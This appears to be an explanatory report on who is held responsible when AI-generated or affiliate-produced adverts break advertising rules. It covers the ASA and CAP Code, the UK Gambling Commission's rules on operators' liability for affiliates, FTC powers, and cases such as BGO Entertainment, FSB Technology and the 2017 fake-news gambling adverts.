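# Who is responsible when AI-generated marketing breaks advertising rules

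## Who takes part in an advert, and how each can be held responsible

Rules against misleading, offensive or irresponsible advertising long predate generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or video in response to a written request (a prompt). Regulators apply these rules to AI-generated adverts as they do to any other. It is harder to determine who is responsible for a breach, because several businesses may be involved in a single advert: the seller, an outside promoter it pays, the company that displays the advert, and the company that supplies the AI tool. The seller may never have seen the advert, and the person who prompted the tool may not have checked everything it produced.

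Much of the practice on this question comes from British gambling, where firms pay outsiders to find customers and a regulator can revoke a firm's licence to trade. The rest comes from UK advertising standards, US consumer protection law, the general law of agency and new labelling laws for AI content.

### From brief to screen

Suppose an online casino wants new customers. The casino is an operator, meaning a business licensed to offer gambling. It sends its affiliates a brief with the welcome bonus and its conditions, the logo, and perhaps some claims to avoid. An affiliate is an independent person or firm that earns money, usually commission, for the customers it sends to a business. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the UK's code for non-broadcast advertising. According to its advice page *Affiliate marketing*, each affiliate has its own web links or discount codes, so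 that the business can count the clicks or sales each one brings in. Some affiliates sign up with the business directly. Others go through an affiliate network, such as Awin or Skimlinks, which recruits affiliates, tracks their customers and pays them.

The affiliate asks an AI tool for twenty short adverts, picks three and uploads them to an advertising platform, a company such as Google that sells ad space and displays the adverts. The affiliate sets a budget and chooses the searches or audiences it wants to reach. The platform's software then selects who sees which advert. When somebody clicks an advert, the link records where the click came from. If that person then opens an account, the operator owes the affiliate its commission.

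| | Decides | Sees | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The offer, the commission, which affiliates to accept | New customers and the links they came through; the advert only if it asks | What customers lose |
| Affiliate network | Which affiliates to admit or expel | Clicks and sales across many affiliates; not necessarily the adverts | A fee or a share of the commission |
| Affiliate | The prompt, which output to use, whom to target | The finished advert | Commission |
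| AI tool provider | How the tool works and which requests it blocks | Prompts and outputs, if it keeps them; rarely where the output ends up | Subscriptions or usage fees |
| Advertising platform | Which adverts to accept and who sees them | The advert and its audience | A price per click or view |

The operator stands to gain the most from the advert but may see only its click figures. One party can also have more than one role. An operator can prompt the AI tool itself, and a platform that writes or assembles adverts as well as displaying them is also an AI tool provider. A post can count as advertising even if no money changes hands. CAP describes a 2020 ruling that a TikTok post with an expired discount code for the hair-styling brand GHD was an advert, even though it earned the influencer no commission.

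### Five ways to assign responsibility

Under *strict liability*, a business is responsible for breaking a rule regardless of intent, knowledge or carelessness. If an AI tool invents a discount and the advert runs, the business has broken the rule even if nobody there noticed. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's self-regulatory body for advertising, works much like this. According to *AI and advertising*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the ASA judges an advert by its likely effect on consumers, not by what the advertiser intended. Sweden's Advertising Ombudsman took a similar approach in August 2025 to an education company that had published misleading information about how to become a nurse. The company explained that an AI tool had generated the text during an internal experiment, but the Ombudsman did not accept this as an excuse, according to the law firm CMS.

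*Liability that needs knowledge or control* falls only on a party that knew of the wrong or could have prevented it. A platform, for instance, might answer for a scam advert only if it left the advert up after a viewer reported it. A party can have knowledge without control, or control without knowledge. An operator may have a contractual right to veto every advert but never look at one, while a tool provider may read about a fraud in the newspaper but have no means of withdrawing the adverts. The threshold for control can be low. According to *Who regulates hidden advertising*, an official guide to the UK regulators, the ASA will probably find that a brand controlled an influencer's post unless the influencer was completely free to decide what to say and when. A post with an affiliate link falls within the ASA's remit without any inquiry into control.

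*Vicarious liability* is responsibility for another person's wrong because of a relationship with them. For example, an employer is liable for a false promise its salesperson made to a customer. Affiliates are normally independent businesses rather than employees, so a court would have to look for some other relationship, such as authority to act on the operator's behalf.

A statute can also place a *duty on a named role*. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a "deployer", meaning anyone who uses an AI system professionally, to disclose that a realistic fake image or video is AI-generated. CMS expects advertisers that use AI tools to count as deployers. In the casino example, though, the affiliate uses the tool, so an operator that only pays commission may not be a deployer.

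The last form of responsibility is *recovery under a contract*, where one party pays first and then claims the money from another. For example, an operator refunds customers misled by an affiliate's advert, then bills the affiliate under a clause where it promised to cover such losses.

### The Advertising Standards Authority

The ASA applies the CAP Code, CAP's rulebook for non-broadcast adverts. The Code's authority comes from agreement rather than statute. According to the ASA's text of the Code, businesses commit to it through membership of trade bodies that belong to CAP, or through contracts with the media that carry their adverts.

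Under Rule 1.8, as published by the ASA, "Primary responsibility for observing the Code falls on marketers", meaning the businesses whose goods or services the adverts promote. Agencies, publishers and "other service suppliers" that help to make or publish an advert also accept a duty to follow the Code.

Others can be responsible alongside the party with primary responsibility, and the rule does not set each party's share. CAP has been more definite about affiliate adverts. The business and the affiliate are both responsible even when the affiliate made the advert alone, and CAP's *Get yourself affiliated with the rules on affiliate marketing* extends this to brands with no control over the content. It is less clear whether the rule covers AI tool providers. "Other service suppliers" could include a company whose software drafted the advert, but a provider that is outside CAP's trade bodies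 and has no contract with the media has not obviously accepted any obligation. The advice in the ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* is for advertisers, who must follow the Code however they made the advert and remain responsible for any AI output they use.

An ASA ruling carries no fine. *Comply with advertising standards*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, lists the sanctions as removal of the advert, refusal of further ad space, bad publicity and, for persistent offenders, referral to a body with legal powers. After an adverse ruling, the advertiser has to promise in writing to amend or withdraw the advert. If it does not, the ASA may pass the case to CAP's compliance team. Under CAP's procedures of January 2025, the team ordinarily gives an advertiser two to five working days to comply, but only about 24 hours if it has already been through an investigation. The team can then ask whoever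 is displaying the advert to take it down. Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo currently volunteer to act quickly on these requests when the breach is clear-cut. The ASA also publishes a list of non-compliant advertisers and sends warnings, called Ad Alerts, to media owners.

The ASA can refer cases to Trading Standards, the local authority service that enforces consumer law. Trading Standards then decides independently whether to act, according to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*. Its options include formal undertakings and prosecution, according to a government answer on the website Parallel Parliament. Referrals are rare. Part 4 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, in force since April 2025, covers brands, content creators, agencies and social media platforms. *Who regulates hidden advertising* notes that it applies whether or not the brand controlled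 the content, which makes it broader than the Code in that respect. Trading Standards and the Competition and Markets Authority, the national consumer regulator, can both enforce it.

For most advertisers, the practical threat is losing reputation and ad space. Being based abroad reduces the risk to an advertiser's reputation more than the risk to its ad space. Clifford Chance's *The Advertising Brief* explains that in these cases the ASA works with foreign counterparts and may ask platforms to restrict or remove the advert.

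### The Gambling Commission

The Gambling Commission, a statutory regulator, licenses operators in Great Britain, and its jurisdiction also covers remote operators that contract with consumers there. After reviewing a licence, the Commission can use section 117 of the *Gambling Act 2005* to issue a warning, change the licence conditions, suspend or revoke the licence, or impose a financial penalty.

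The Act sets no upper limit on the penalty. Under the Gambling Commission's *Statement of principles for determining financial penalties* (2017, revised October 2025), the penalty normally has two parts. The first removes the operator's gain or reflects consumers' losses, where the Commission can calculate them. The second is punitive and usually starts from a percentage of the operator's gross gambling yield (roughly, stakes minus winnings) during the breach. The percentage ranges from under 1% for the least serious breaches to between 10% and 15% for the most serious. For a mid-level breach (3% to 4.99%) by an operator with a yield of £20 million over the period, the punitive part would start at between £600,000 and £998,000. The Commission can then adjust for aggravating or mitigating facts, add a sum for deterrence and deduct 5% to 30% for early resolution. It keeps enough to cover its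 costs and passes the rest to the government's Consolidated Fund.

Only licence holders face this penalty, so the Gambling Commission addresses the conduct of unlicensed affiliates through operators. Its Licence Conditions and Codes of Practice (LCCP) make operators responsible for third parties they contract with. In its guidance on emails and text messages, *Affiliates or third parties* (2021), the Commission tells operators that it considers them "primarily responsible" for breaches when affiliates do the marketing. This is not quite strict liability, because an operator whose affiliate contacts people who have barred themselves from gambling can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable steps. However, the Commission is unlikely to accept that defence if one person's mistake was enough to let the message through.

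In *Gambling Harm* (2026), the House of Lords Liaison Committee criticises the "insufficiency of the current partially self-regulatory model" and calls for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising. The committee also considered whether to license affiliates directly, which would give the Commission power over them that it now lacks. *UK rejects Lords' call for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government rejected the ban but said it would look for a way to amend the Gambling Act, which restricts what ministers can do about online gambling adverts.

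### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) treats a practice as deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. This definition does not require intent. The FTC can investigate almost any person or company in commerce, with exceptions such as banks and common carriers, and its power does not depend on a licence or contract. An operator, an affiliate, a network, a platform and an AI tool provider could all be defendants. Section 5 also covers foreign conduct that is likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States.

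The FTC can act against a company more easily than it can get money from it. It can bring an administrative case, which ends in an order to stop or in a settlement without admission of liability, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744*, a 2024 law firm note, explains that the FTC cannot normally obtain civil penalties just because an advert was deceptive. It can obtain them when a company breaks an order it is already under, and the current maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The Supreme Court limited the FTC further in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that its power to seek injunctions does not let it collect money for consumers, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

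What the FTC must prove about a defendant's state of mind depends on the remedy it seeks. If it seeks refunds after an administrative order, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the advert broke one of the FTC's specific trade rules, the FTC must prove actual or implied knowledge to obtain civil penalties, but the company owes compensation for the injury regardless of what it knew.

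### Who gets named, who gets fined and who pays

These three questions can have different answers for the same advert, though people often confuse them. The first to consider is who the ASA names in a ruling. In a 2014 case that CAP describes, an affiliate sent a gambling advert to a child by mistake. The brand, Club Website Ltd, blamed the affiliate's administrative error, but the ASA upheld the complaint and named the brand. In September 2026 the ASA ruled against an affiliate, Smart Gravity, whose advert for "Mega Bonuses" had appeared after a search for "help with gambling". Smart Gravity replied that it runs a comparison site and no gambling services of its own, the ASA records. SBC News' *ASA takes action against Smart Gravity after user’s search* (2026) reports that the company also said it had a list of blocked search terms to keep its adverts away from people seeking help. The ASA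 still found the advert socially irresponsible. The next month it upheld a similar complaint about an affiliate's advert that followed a search for "self exclusion bookies", as Tupikova (2026) reports in *ASA Upholds Complaint Over Optival Self-Exclusion Search Ad*.

None of these rulings could include a fine. If an affiliate's advert also puts an operator in breach of its licence, the Gambling Commission can fine the operator, even if the ASA never named it. The affiliate that wrote the advert pays the Commission nothing.

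Contracts largely determine who bears the cost in the end. RPC's *New CAP guidance on affiliate marketing*, another law firm's note, advises businesses to put safeguards into their affiliate contracts, but warns that the marketer is still responsible for an affiliate's errors. A contract can shift costs between the parties, but it cannot change whom the regulator holds to account. Even with a contract, the marketer may be unable to recover the money, because the affiliate is too small to pay or is in another country, or because a court refuses to let a company pass on a penalty for its own breach. Unless their terms provide otherwise, the platform keeps what it charged for the clicks and the AI tool provider keeps its subscription fee.

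## A gambling operator fined for its affiliates' adverts (BGO Entertainment, 2017)

In May 2017 the Gambling Commission fined BGO Entertainment, an online gambling company, £300,000 for misleading adverts. More than half of them had appeared on affiliates' websites. It was the Commission's first financial penalty for advertising failings, according to its *Gambling business fined £300,000 for misleading advertising* (2017). The case is older than generative AI, but the rule that made BGO responsible for its affiliates is still in force.

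### Twenty-three adverts and a slow response

From May 2015 the LCCP required operators to state in their adverts any significant limits on a promotion, such as a minimum stake before a bonus becomes payable. In June the Commission identified BGO as one of several operators not complying, according to CMS's *Gambling Commission issues landmark fine to BGO for misleading advertising*. The Commission's own statement dates its first concerns about BGO to July. The Commission dealt with the company informally for over a year. BGO repeatedly replied that it understood its obligations, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Gambling Commission serve some stark warnings to operators* (2017), but misleading adverts kept appearing.

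BGO told the Commission in 2016 that it would have its whole website audited by CAP's copy advice service, which checks adverts against the CAP Code. It is unclear whether the audit took place. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, writes that it never did. CMS writes that BGO "undertook" an audit, which may mean that it carried one out or only that it promised to.

The Commission opened a formal licence review in September 2016. It found nine misleading adverts on BGO's own website, dating from 17 July 2015 to 21 July 2016, and fourteen on affiliates' websites, dating from 4 February to 18 October 2016. According to these dates, given by CMS, all twenty-three adverts came after the Commission had first singled out BGO, and the affiliates' adverts continued into the month after the formal review began.

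The Commission found that BGO had breached two LCCP provisions: 5.1.7, which then covered adverts for bonuses and free bets, and 1.1.2, which makes operators responsible for third parties. As well as fining BGO, the Commission gave it a formal warning, which stays on file and counts against the company if the Commission finds further breaches.

The Commission formally fined BGO for the adverts, which put it in breach of the two provisions. But it also found that BGO had not taken timely and effective action and had given inaccurate assurances that it had fixed the problem. Lewis Silkin thought the slow response had troubled the regulator more than the adverts. Christopher Rees-Gay, a gambling lawyer quoted in Out-Law News' *Gambling regulator issues first fine over advertising failings*, saw the case as an early sign that the Commission would treat repeated breaches as a serious aggravating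 factor.

An operator can be fined even if it corrects its adverts promptly. ElectraWorks, another operator, removed its offending adverts once the Commission alerted it. The Commission still reviewed the operator's licence and fined it over fourteen adverts on its own website, according to CMS Law-Now's *ElectraWorks fined for advertising failings as CAP releases new gambling guidance* (2018).

The other operator, Lottoland, had given customers the impression that they were entering a lottery when they were betting on its result. It admitted the failings and settled for £150,000, half of what BGO paid. Andrew Tait and Andrew Cotton, lawyers writing for Cecile Park Media (2017), note that Lottoland had breached the same two provisions as BGO, and suggest that Lottoland's cooperation and BGO's record of ignored warnings may explain the difference. The Lottoland case was also smaller, involving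 one customer complaint and one instance of non-compliant affiliate marketing. The two cases suggest that misleading adverts are enough for a sanction and that the operator's response affects the sanction's form and size. They do not show what the penalty would be for affiliates' adverts alone, because the Commission announced a single sum for everything BGO had done.

BGO's response matters more to a licensing regulator than it would to a court deciding whether one advert was misleading, because the Commission also has to decide whether a company is fit to keep trading. BGO's inaction raised doubts about its fitness, according to Kemp Little's *Gambling Advertising*. The Commission suspended BGO's licence in October 2021 over concerns that included a failure to protect consumers (Gambling Commission, *Suspension of licence*, 2021). BGO then surrendered the licence (Payment Expert, *ICO to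 review BGO’s database sale*, 2021).

### How an advertising code becomes a licence condition

The ASA cannot fine anyone, but the Gambling Commission can fine an operator for breaking the CAP Code, because the LCCP and the Gambling Act make compliance with the Code a condition of the operator's licence.

Under social responsibility code provision 5.1.6, set out in the Gambling Commission's *Compliance with advertising codes*, licensees now "must comply with the advertising codes of practice" issued by CAP and its broadcast counterpart, BCAP. (The equivalent rule for lottery licences is now numbered 5.1.7, but it is not the 5.1.7 that BGO broke.) Section 82 of the Gambling Act, *Compliance with code of practice* (2005), makes it a condition of every operating licence that the licensee ensures compliance with the Commission's social responsibility provisions. An operator that breaks the CAP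 Code therefore breaches both 5.1.6 and its licence.

Suppose an affiliate asks an AI tool for a short advert and publishes the result, "£50 free bet", which leaves out that customers must first stake £50 of their own. The advert breaches the CAP Code because it omits a significant condition. Provision 1.1.2 makes the operator responsible for the affiliate's conduct, so the operator's licence is at risk. This is true whether a person or a program wrote the advert, and even if nobody at the operator read it.

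Provision 5.1.9 of the LCCP, in the Gambling Commission's *Marketing*, also requires an advert for a bonus to present all the significant conditions. If there is no room, it must include as much as will fit and make clear that conditions apply, and an online advert must have the full conditions no more than one click away.

The LCCP also contains "ordinary code" provisions, which describe good practice. The Commission may consider a departure from them when it reviews a licence, but it cannot fine an operator for one. The gambling industry's own advertising code comes under an ordinary provision, 5.1.8, so the Commission can fine an operator for breaking the CAP Code but not for breaking the industry's code.

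Sarah Gardner, the Commission's acting chief executive, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee in June 2026 that the Commission had "hardwired" the advertising codes into licences to give the system a "hard regulatory backstop". The quotations come from the transcript of *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry* (2026), which the witnesses had not had a chance to correct. Gardner said that the ASA refers repeated or persistent breaches to the Commission. Most breaches therefore stay with the ASA. Asked whether any operator had lost its licence after a referral, Gardner did not know without checking, but said that some referrals had led to fines. One concerned adverts on child-accessible web pages about a football club.

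### What an operator's contract with an affiliate must contain

Provision 1.1.2 begins: "Licensees are responsible for the actions of third parties with whom they contract". It covers third parties that provide any aspect of the business related to the licensed activities. Clifton (2017) notes that this includes advertising networks as well as affiliates. David Clifton, a gambling lawyer, suspected that some operators did not realise how broad the provision was.

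Unlike the rule on marketing to people who have excluded themselves from gambling, 1.1.2 has no defence in its text for an operator that took all reasonable steps. It does tell operators what to put in their contracts. According to the Gambling Commission's *Responsibility for third parties*, the contract must

- require the third party, when it acts for the operator, to behave as if it held the licence and had to follow the same conditions and codes;
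- oblige it to give the operator the information that the operator reasonably needs for its reports to the Commission;
- let the operator end the contract promptly if it reasonably believes that the third party has broken the contract or acted against the aims of gambling regulation. For affiliates, this includes breaking an advertising code.

Licence condition 16.1.1 requires operators to have another termination clause in their contracts with anyone who places adverts for them. It aims to keep gambling adverts off websites that offer pirated films and music. The Regulatory Policy Committee, a government advisory body, assessed this requirement in *Placing digital adverts responsibly* (2017).

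The Commission has no power over affiliates, so it uses these terms to make the operator impose the rules by contract. An affiliate that publishes a misleading advert then breaches its contract with the operator, and only the operator can enforce that contract.

Affiliate networks complicate this because an operator may have a contract with the network but none with the hundreds of affiliates the network recruits, and 1.1.2 refers only to third parties "with whom they contract". The first required term may close the gap, since a network that must behave as if it held the licence must presumably also take responsibility for its own contractors, as 1.1.2 would require of a licensee. None of the cases here tested that reading.

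Most operators will want more than the minimum. In *Keeping Affiliates in Line*, a law firm's advice from 2020, Paterson recommends either forbidding affiliates to alter the operator's own material or requiring approval before they publish anything they have written or changed. She also suggests a right to withhold an affiliate's share of revenue after a breach. Prior approval is manageable when an affiliate publishes one review a week but much harder when it uses an AI tool to produce hundreds of variations. An operator that skips the check is just as responsible.

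### The same rule applied to partner-run websites (FSB Technology, 2020)

Three years after the BGO fine, the Commission applied 1.1.2 to a different kind of third party. FSB Technology ran "white label" gambling sites, where it held the licence but each site carried another company's brand. The brand owner sometimes also handled marketing and customer relations, which made it more involved in the gambling business than an affiliate, whose job ends once it has delivered a customer.

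In May 2020 FSB agreed to pay £600,000 after an investigation into three partner-run websites, according to the Gambling Commission's *Warning over third party responsibilities as FSB receive sanctions* (2020). The failings lasted from January 2017 to August 2019, and many were unrelated to advertising. For example, one customer spent £282,000 over 18 months without adequate checks. The marketing failings included a partner's email to 2,324 people who had excluded themselves from gambling, and a banner advert with cartoon nudity on a website offering unauthorised access to copyrighted material.

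The partner broke its agreement with FSB by placing the banner, but FSB still had to answer for it. CMS's *Gambling Commission penalises FSB for regulatory failings* explains that FSB's contracts required partners to follow the rules, but the Commission found that they did not give FSB enough oversight. The Commission also thought that with reasonable checks FSB would have seen warning signs about this partner, which was clearly associated with a disreputable unlicensed website. The settlement added licence conditions requiring FSB to investigate each partner before signing a contract and again every year.

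The Commission said afterwards that it holds licensees "fully responsible for third party relationships". That statement and the text of 1.1.2 both sound like strict liability, but the Commission also found both operators themselves at fault, BGO for ignoring warnings and FSB for failing to supervise its partners. Neither case shows what the Commission would do to an operator that had vetted its affiliate, monitored its adverts and removed a bad one within the hour. That operator would still be responsible under the wording of 1.1.2, but it is less certain that the Commission would fine it.

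Other white-label cases have followed. TGP Europe held the licence behind many of the Asian-facing betting brands that sponsor British football teams. It paid £316,250 in April 2023, partly for failures in overseeing its partners, according to CMS Law-Now's *TGP fined for AML and social responsibility failures* (2023). It left the British market in May 2025 after another Commission investigation.

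### Enforcement and guidance in 2025 and 2026

The Commission has kept the rule but does not appear to have publicly used it much against affiliate advertising lately. The Gambling Commission's (2026) enforcement list runs to 23 October 2026, and none of its headlines from 2025 or 2026 mentions affiliates or advertising. Headlines are a rough guide, since "regulatory failures" could include either. But the Commission's headlines used to be more explicit about such cases. For example, a September 2022 headline said that Betway faced a £400,000 fine "for marketing on children's webpages".

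Current guidance puts less weight on the contract and more on supervision. In *Licensees responsibilities for third parties*, the Gambling Commission expects operators to check that a third party is competent and reliable, and then to keep enough control over its work to ensure that it follows the LCCP. An operator could lose its licence if it no longer controls its third parties.

Helen Stewart, a compliance specialist, goes further in *UKGC and affiliates* (2026). She argues that a well-drafted agreement and initial checks are no longer enough, and that the Commission wants evidence of how operators monitor affiliates, how quickly they find problems and who deals with them. She admits that this is hard for an operator with hundreds of affiliates in several countries, some of them hidden behind networks. Her account fits the guidance, but her main example of enforcement is the FSB case,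 which was already six years old when she wrote.

### Should the regulator license affiliates instead?

The argument for holding operators responsible is partly practical. Paterson thinks the Commission does not want to license affiliates, although existing law arguably allows it, because it is much easier to hold a relatively small number of operators to account. Operators also have a licence to lose, and they control the affiliates' income. An affiliate may be one person with a website in another country, whom a British regulator would struggle to find or fine. The ASA has also argued from fairness in its rulings on affiliates, saying that a business that gains customers from an advert should not be able to disown it.

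The pressure does seem to reach affiliates. Paterson writes that by 2020 many operators had drastically cut their affiliate programmes and some had closed them. She gives no figures. Affiliates that had followed the rules presumably lost work too.

The arrangement is weak because an affiliate dropped by one operator can carry on with the others. Under 1.1.2 the operator must be able to end the contract, but it need not warn anyone else, and the affiliate has no licence for the Commission to revoke. Apart from a rare referral to Trading Standards, the affiliate mainly faces bad publicity from an ASA ruling, which may be little punishment for a small website that can change its name.

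Provision 1.1.2 does not help when the company that benefits from the adverts holds no licence. Responsible Affiliates in Gambling (RAiG), a trade body, told the Lords committee in June 2026 that the current model "is not operating effectively". *Written evidence from Responsible Affiliates in Gambling* describes affiliates that send people to unlicensed gambling sites, including people who have signed up to Gamstop, the national self-exclusion scheme. RAiG wants the Commission to license affiliates, as a Lords committee recommended in 2020. Platforms could then refuse gambling adverts from anyone without a licence.

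RAiG's evidence needs some caution because its members would gain from a rule that kept competitors out. A rogue affiliate also wouldn't apply for a licence just because one existed. Licensing would help mostly by letting platforms check a list of licensed affiliates, and a similar check has begun without a licensing law. RAiG says that, for searches showing an intent to gamble, Google now accepts paid adverts only from RAiG affiliates. A private company and a trade body therefore decide which affiliates may advertise there. The restriction doesn't cover unpaid search results, where RAiG says rogue affiliates still appear.

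Gardner said in evidence that in the previous financial year the Commission sent 740 cease-and-desist notices to illegal advertisers and operators and reported almost 400,000 web addresses to search engines, which removed just under 270,000 of them. These measures help against adverts for unlicensed casinos, but the Commission can't use them to discipline an affiliate that writes misleading adverts for a licensed one. Licensing affiliates would let it do so, since an affiliate that lost its licence could not simply move to another operator. However, the Commission would then have to vet and supervise many small businesses, work that the present system leaves to operators.

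Britain could license affiliates and still keep 1.1.2. An operator in BGO's position would then still answer for the fourteen adverts, and the affiliates that published them could be fined too. Successive governments have not done this. The 2023 white paper on gambling reform left operators accountable for their affiliates, according to iGBA's *UK white paper reaffirms operators’ accountability for affiliates*.

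## Operators held responsible for fake news stories they had not seen (Ladbrokes, Sky Vegas, 888 and Casumo, 2017)

On 13 September 2017 the ASA ruled against Ladbrokes, Sky Vegas, 888 and Casumo over adverts that looked like news stories. The four operators said they had neither written nor approved the adverts, but the ASA held them responsible because the adverts benefited them.

### The story of William

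All four adverts told the story of William, who was more than £130,000 in debt after selling his house and paying for his wife's cancer treatment. One night in a hospital lobby, tired and "a bit depressed", he came across an online casino's offer. He won over 30 times his annual salary in a single spin, paid the bills, bought back the house and paid for an expensive honeymoon.

Little but the brand and the offer changed between versions. The Ladbrokes version offered 600 free chances at a game called Age of the Gods, according to the ASA, while the Sky Vegas version offered £10 to play a jackpot game. Several versions ended with invented readers' comments. One comment, in a later version for Gala Bingo, mentioned a job at the American burger chain Jack in the Box. British patients don't usually pay for cancer treatment either, so somebody had probably adapted an American advert.

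SBC News (2017) reported nine complaints about the four operators' adverts. The ASA found two kinds of breach. Rules 2.1 and 2.3 of the CAP Code require adverts to be obviously identifiable as adverts and to make their commercial intent clear. The operators' adverts had the layout of a news article and referred to "our own Daily News reporter". The casino's banners did not make it clear that the page was an advert, because real news sites carry banners too.

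The 888 and Casumo versions had the word "Advertorial" at the top, but the ASA did not accept this as a label. It understood an advertorial to be paid content in an editorial style, and these stories had no genuine editorial content around them. The word was also small enough to miss.

William's story also broke the gambling rules by suggesting that gambling can be an escape from problems such as depression and a solution to money worries. Two parts of rule 16.3 forbid these suggestions, and rule 16.1 requires gambling adverts to be socially responsible.

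### What the operators said

Each operator blamed somebody outside the company.

| | Sightings in 2017 | Who made the advert | Precautions the operator described | Its response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 888 | 21 March, 6 July | An affiliate | Contract terms that the advert broke | Ended the agreement and warned its other partners |
| Casumo | 21 March | A "media buyer", a firm that buys ad space | Guidelines for partners that reflected the CAP Code | Asked the media buyer to send it all content for approval |
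| Sky Vegas | 29 April | An affiliate | Contractual duty to get every advert approved; monitoring software; staff training; regular reminders to affiliates | Ended the agreement |
| Ladbrokes | 2 June | An affiliate it could not identify | Contract terms that the advert broke | Warned its affiliates and sent them new guidance |

Sky Vegas gave the fullest defence. It told the ASA that it had not commissioned, approved or discussed the advert. It also said that the affiliate had never submitted the advert for approval, and that it would have rejected it.

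Racing Post's *Ladbrokes Coral to act on affiliates after falling foul of advertising authority* reports that a single affiliate ran the advert and that all four firms had stopped working with that affiliate. The rulings are less definite. Ladbrokes had dismissed an affiliate over a similar advert but did not know who was behind this one. Casumo told the ASA that it drops partners who break its guidelines, but did not say that it had dropped this one.

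### Why the ASA held them responsible

The ASA did not reject any of these accounts. In all four rulings, it noted that the adverts promoted the operator's products and sent people to the operator's website. It held the operators responsible "as the beneficiaries of the marketing material" and expected them to respond to its investigation.

The ASA had used the same wording about Massillon Victory, which ran a competition website. In October 2013 an affiliate ran a pop-up disguised as a survey of Amazon's visitors, which led people towards a subscription costing £74 a month. The ASA held Massillon Victory responsible as the beneficiary, but not Amazon, because neither Amazon nor anyone acting on its behalf had run the advert. A company is therefore not responsible for an advert just because the advert names it.

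According to CMS, the ASA reached the same result on 2 August 2017, six weeks before the William rulings, when it ruled against Sky Bingo, a brand owned by the same company as Sky Vegas. An affiliate had published a fake news story about a McDonald's employee who won £296,121 on her lunch break. The ASA accepted that the affiliate had bypassed Sky Bingo's approval process, and Sky Bingo had the advert taken down on the day it heard of the complaint. The ASA still upheld the complaint under rule 1.8, which gives marketers primary responsibility. The rule gives no reason for this, but in the William rulings the ASA reasoned that marketers gain from the advert.

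On 4 October the ASA ruled on the Gala Bingo version, which had appeared on a website called 365dailynews, according to CMS (2017). This time the ASA also named an intermediary, the affiliate marketing company ClickDealer. Gala Bingo had an agreement with ClickDealer, which had an agreement with the sub-affiliate that wrote the story. The ruling does not name the sub-affiliate. The ASA held Gala Bingo responsible as the beneficiary "along with the affiliate marketer", and told both companies to take care with future adverts, including those their affiliates prepared.

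### What no longer matters if benefit is enough

Under the benefit test, it makes no difference who wrote the advert, whether the operator agreed to it or how hard the operator tried to prevent it. The ASA gave the same decision and instructions to Sky Vegas, which described approval procedures and monitoring software, and to Ladbrokes, which could not say which affiliate it was dealing with. An operator therefore could not defend itself by showing that an affiliate's AI tool had invented William.

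The prospect of gain seems to be enough to establish responsibility. The ASA did not ask how many customers the story had brought in, and CAP explains a series of rulings from 2024 by saying that the brands and influencers "could gain financially" from the links.

One of those rulings shows that the ASA does not apply the test to everyone who earns money from an advert. An influencer, Jess Sheppard, posted an unlabelled affiliate link to a gilet made by the clothing brand TALA. She got the link through LTK, an affiliate network. TALA told the ASA that it had no relationship with Sheppard and could not see who used LTK's links, so it could not check their adverts. The ASA held TALA jointly responsible with Sheppard because TALA had "benefitted monetarily". LTK also earned money, through a commission from TALA that rose with sales, but the ASA gave LTK no instruction.

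ClickDealer had been in a similar position in 2017 and did receive one, and the ASA did not explain the difference. It may have helped that LTK had described itself as a technology provider, not an advertiser or creator. An AI tool provider could describe itself the same way. If earning any income from an advert were enough to make a company responsible, a company that charged an affiliate for each generated image would be responsible too, and none of these rulings extends responsibility that far.

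The ASA still holds sellers responsible for affiliates' posts they had no part in. In May 2026 it upheld a complaint about an influencer's video of Christmas cushions she had bought herself. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, reports that the ASA treated both the influencer and the seller as responsible.

### The incentive to supervise affiliates

Operators are held responsible even when they have been careful, so they can be sure of avoiding an adverse ruling only by preventing adverts that break the rules. They can check adverts before publication, search for ones they have not approved, or work with fewer affiliates. In evidence to the House of Lords Liaison Committee in 2026, the ASA said that holding operators responsible gives them "a strong incentive for oversight". It also said that operators' oversight of affiliates had improved since 2020, though compliance problems remained. The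 ASA was assessing a system it helps to run, and it gave no figures for affiliates.

In a similar case in 2022, the ASA ruled against Rank, another gambling company, over an advert that presented a game as a way to make money and relieve financial worries. According to CMS (2022), the affiliate WakeApp had designed the advert without Rank's knowledge. Rank agreed with the complaint and dropped WakeApp, which could not explain why it had published an advert that broke its own policies.

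The principle covers where an advert appears as well as its content. The ASA's *Recognising Online Affiliate Marketing* warns businesses that they remain responsible for adverts they "ultimately reap the benefits of", even if they give affiliates free rein over targeting. In 2025 the ASA upheld a complaint about a Hollywoodbets advert on an esports website that the operator's affiliate, Clever Advertising, had judged suitable for gambling adverts. SBC News (2025) noted that most of the recent rulings had concerned adverts placed by operators themselves. This may be because affiliates are behaving better or because operators are using fewer of them.

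Even operators that want to supervise their affiliates find it difficult. Garner (2018), in *SKY BET'S AFFILIATE PROGRAMME*, an article for the affiliate trade, explains that a dishonest affiliate can disguise its links in many ways, and that an operator may struggle to spot its brand beside unsuitable content. Garner describes new software that searches affiliates' pages for unapproved changes. If an affiliate alters an approved page, the operator can freeze the affiliate's account until it has rechecked the page. The William adverts should have been fairly easy to find this way because they repeated the same sentences, but an affiliate with an AI tool could tell a different story on every website.

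The Gambling Commission still takes an operator's precautions into account. On the day of the four rulings, a spokeswoman said the Commission expected operators to have "a clear view" of what their affiliates did for them, and would use its powers against operators that didn't. Sky Vegas' monitoring software made no difference to the ASA's decision, but it could have helped Sky Vegas if the Commission had considered a fine.

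### Is it fair to the operator?

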